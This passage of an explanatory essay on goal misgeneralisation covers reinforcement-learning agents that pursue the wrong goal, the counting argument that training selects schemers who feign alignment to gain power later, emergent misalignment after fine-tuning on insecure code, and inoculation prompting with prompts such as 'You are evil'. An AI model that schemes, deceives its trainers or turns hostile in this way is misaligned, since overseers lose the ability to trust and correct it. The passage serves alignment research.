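Cases outside the laboratory are harder to classify, because the feedback may have been wrong. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from mostly innocent questions and then extended that goal to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred such advice. In that case the example isn't goal misgeneralisation,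 because the model learned what the feedback rewarded, just as it would learn to write long answers if a reward model scored them higher. Shah, Varma and colleagues leave the question open.

### Why competence makes the failure worse

In a new situation, an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do much worse than one that breaks down and usually achieves nothing. Shah, Varma and colleagues show this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner.

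When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced its partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake, but it kept following the partner.

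Ordinary improvements to an agent can increase this kind of harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving the world model makes the agent less likely to fail through incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

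### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

The argument about indistinguishable rules applies fully when rewards replace labels. The preference for easily available cues also seems to carry over, since agents in the games relied on position and colour. However, Shah, Varma and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, as Langosco and colleagues did. The examples show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

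The theorems on minimum degree, suppression and margins do not apply directly to agents. They concern small or simplified networks trained from random weights on data with a fixed distribution. An agent's actions partly determine which situations it encounters, so its own success can lead it into situations unlike those in its training.

In one game, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters on contact. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

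An agent that keeps learning may also correct itself. In another game, the agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became better at chopping, it destroyed nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough standing. But when the experimenters changed the game so that an empty forest could not regrow, the agent still chopped down every tree, which left no reward from which it could learn to do better.

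Pretrained language models are a more encouraging case than the CoinRun agent, which started from random weights and had no prior knowledge that people collect coins. A modern language model already represents many human concepts, including instructions and the intentions behind them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that goals may misgeneralise to some degree in new environments, but argues that this is not enough to predict catastrophe. It also disputes the assumption that a superintelligent system would have only a primitive understanding of what people ask for.

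This objection is reasonable, since a model is less likely to learn a shortcut when the core feature is already available. But a model can represent the right concept without acting on it, as the car-wash questions showed. Pretraining also makes unintended concepts available, such as what a user would approve of or how a malicious person would answer.

### Counting the goals that fit

The number of functions that fit all the training data grows rapidly with the number of unseen inputs, and almost all of these functions are wrong on at least one of those inputs. The counting argument applies the same reasoning to goals. Many goals fit the training data and only a few are intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one.

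*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses an argument that training is likely to produce schemers, systems that pretend to share their designers' goals during training in order to gain power later. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. In some sense, then, more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward, so other things being equal, training should select a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, which concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training wouldn't produce it.

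Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They take an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit inputs (counting leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

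19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet the network did generalise.

Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks scored below 53% on a task where chance was 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training did not end at them.

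According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle. The probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random.

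Belrose and Pope are right that training does not sample functions uniformly. In the three-bit example, uniform sampling would return x3 only once in sixteen tries, whereas models with a strong preference for low degree return it, or something close to it, nearly every time. But x3 is the worst of the sixteen functions, so a learner can be far from uniform and still choose the wrong one. The addition network's success is evidence that training avoids memorisation, but not that it avoids shortcuts, which also do well on new examples similar to the training data.

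Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has a definite goal at all. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at small black dots, and they think there is no fact about which one it is "really" aiming at. They care instead about whether the system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. The mismatch between actor and critic in CoinRun supports part of this view. But the designer can still ask what the agent will do when the coin moves, because "go right" and "go to the coin" predict different actions even if neither describes an inner goal.

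### Counting parameter settings instead

A common reply to Belrose and Pope still relies on counting, but counts the settings of a network's memory that implement each rule. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory. A simple rule that needs 100 bits leaves 900 free, so 2^900 settings implement it. A lookup table that needs 600 bits leaves 400 free, so only 2^400 settings implement it. The simple rule is therefore 2^500 times as common, and the count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Valle Pérez and colleagues gave this explanation of simplicity bias.

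Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how likely random initial parameters are to fall in the region around a trained network's parameters where its outputs stay nearly the same. They move the trained parameters in many directions, measure how far each move goes before the outputs change by more than a small fixed amount, and estimate the probability from these distances. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate was about one in 10^360,000,000.

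Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller region of parameter space, as the reply predicts, although its region had been larger for much of the run. The method tends to underestimate the size of these regions, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know by how much. The comparison also does not test intended goals against unintended ones, because a network with a shortcut, unlike the poisoned one, would do well on the held-out images. Nobody has measured which kind of goal occupies more of the parameter space.

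If simpler functions are given more weight, it is unclear what counting functions adds. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost every possible value of the bias is wrong, but someone who guesses about 0.6 will be very nearly right. The commenter also notes that an enormous number of strange rules would have fitted the CoinRun levels in which a few coins were placed at random, yet the agent still learned to go for the coin.

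Defenders of the counting argument answer that CoinRun agents cannot scheme. They argue that once a system can plan and understands that it is in training, every long-term goal is compatible with good behaviour, so the training data no longer rule any out. They also argue that the unintended goals outweigh the intended one under any reasonable weighting. The critic replies that the same reasoning would seem to rule out much that works, such as assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training. Both sides recognise that deception needs extra computation, which may make training less likely to produce it.

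A preference for simple rules doesn't necessarily favour the intended goal, either. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values involve so many special cases and fine distinctions that a cruder rule could be much simpler and still comply on most training inputs. In the terms used by Marty and colleagues, the intended goal has a long description, and a designer has to supply enough exceptions to the cruder rule to justify that length.

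The counting argument is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce, but that does not make the intended goal likely. The outcome depends on which of the goals that fit the training data is easiest to learn, and this varies with the data. The CoinRun agent learned to move right if every training level had the coin at the end, but learned to reach the coin if 2% of the levels had it elsewhere.

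### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuned language models provide a newer example of training data that a model can fit in more than one way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it often gave harmful or hostile answers, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

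The intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational. A helpful assistant would supply insecure code for a lesson, so a model can fit the educational examples without becoming less helpful.

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit its training data with a narrow rule, "give harmful advice on medical questions", or a broad one, "give harmful advice". Both rules fit equally well because every training question is medical. The subject of the question is the same throughout training, like the frozen bit that the minimum-degree interpolator leaves out in the experiments by Abbe and colleagues.

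The comparison is weaker because fine-tuning starts from a model that already behaves well on other subjects, so the smallest change might be expected to leave that behaviour alone. Turner, Soligo and colleagues have argued that a model still learns the broad change more easily. A plausible reason is that pretraining text contains many careless and malicious characters, so the model can already represent one. The broad rule needs only a shift towards that character, while the narrow rule also needs a condition that turns the shift off outside medicine. In the compression account, this condition lengthens the description and saves nothing on the training data, however many medical examples there are.

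*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some indirect support. It tried 29 learning-rate schedules with one model and one training subject. None produced a model that fitted the training data at least as well and also behaved better on other subjects. We would expect this if the broad change were the easy way to fit the data, but changing the learning rate is only one way to search for a narrow solution.

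The broad change is also far from complete. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on three subjects, collecting eight answers to each of 168 questions from outside the training subject.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers outside that subject |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Finance | 34.5% |
| Sports | 27.3% |

These models behaved acceptably about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, so "a change of character" exaggerates what happened to them. A model that had adopted the rule "give harmful advice" would have given harmful answers close to 100% of the time.

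The effect can also depend on irrelevant details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this apparent realignment came from a difference in answer length, which was apparently acting as a shortcut. After the experimenters evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work had implied.

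### An instruction that explains the bad behaviour

The result with educational code suggests a remedy for cases where a designer cannot remove unwanted behaviour from the training data. The designer adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour during training, which can give the model another way to fit the data, and leaves the instruction out afterwards. Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this method.

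One of them, subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", gives a simple theory. Training changes a model only as far as the training answers differ from what the model would have produced anyway. If an instruction already brings out the unwanted trait, little remains to learn. In symbols,

change without the instruction ≈ k·(T_data − T_instructed),

where T_data is the strength of the trait in the training answers, T_instructed is its strength in the model's answers when it receives the instruction before training, and k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

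Suppose T_data is 0.9 and k is 0.5. An instruction that produces the trait at a strength of 0.8 leaves a change of only 0.05. If the instruction produces it at a strength of 1, the change is −0.05, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) ran a small test of the theory using training answers that were both playful and brief, with playfulness as the wanted trait. It used half of a set of 3,372 instructions for training and the other half for evaluation. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer. Some other combinations of traits overshot, as in the example with a change of −0.05.

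The paper subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time" applied the method to insecure code by training a model with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the model showed no emergent misalignment when that instruction was removed or replaced with one to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The model had still learned the behaviour, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the prompt "You are evil" easily elicited it again. In effect, the designer had deliberately created a shortcut. The instruction accompanied the bad behaviour throughout training, so the model could learn to misbehave when the instruction was present, and the designer relied on the instruction being absent later.

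The cue the model learned was also broader than the instruction. The model gave some misaligned answers when told "You write insecure code", and also when told "You write secure code". Without mentioning malice, both prompts describe the model as writing code, which it had done in every training example.
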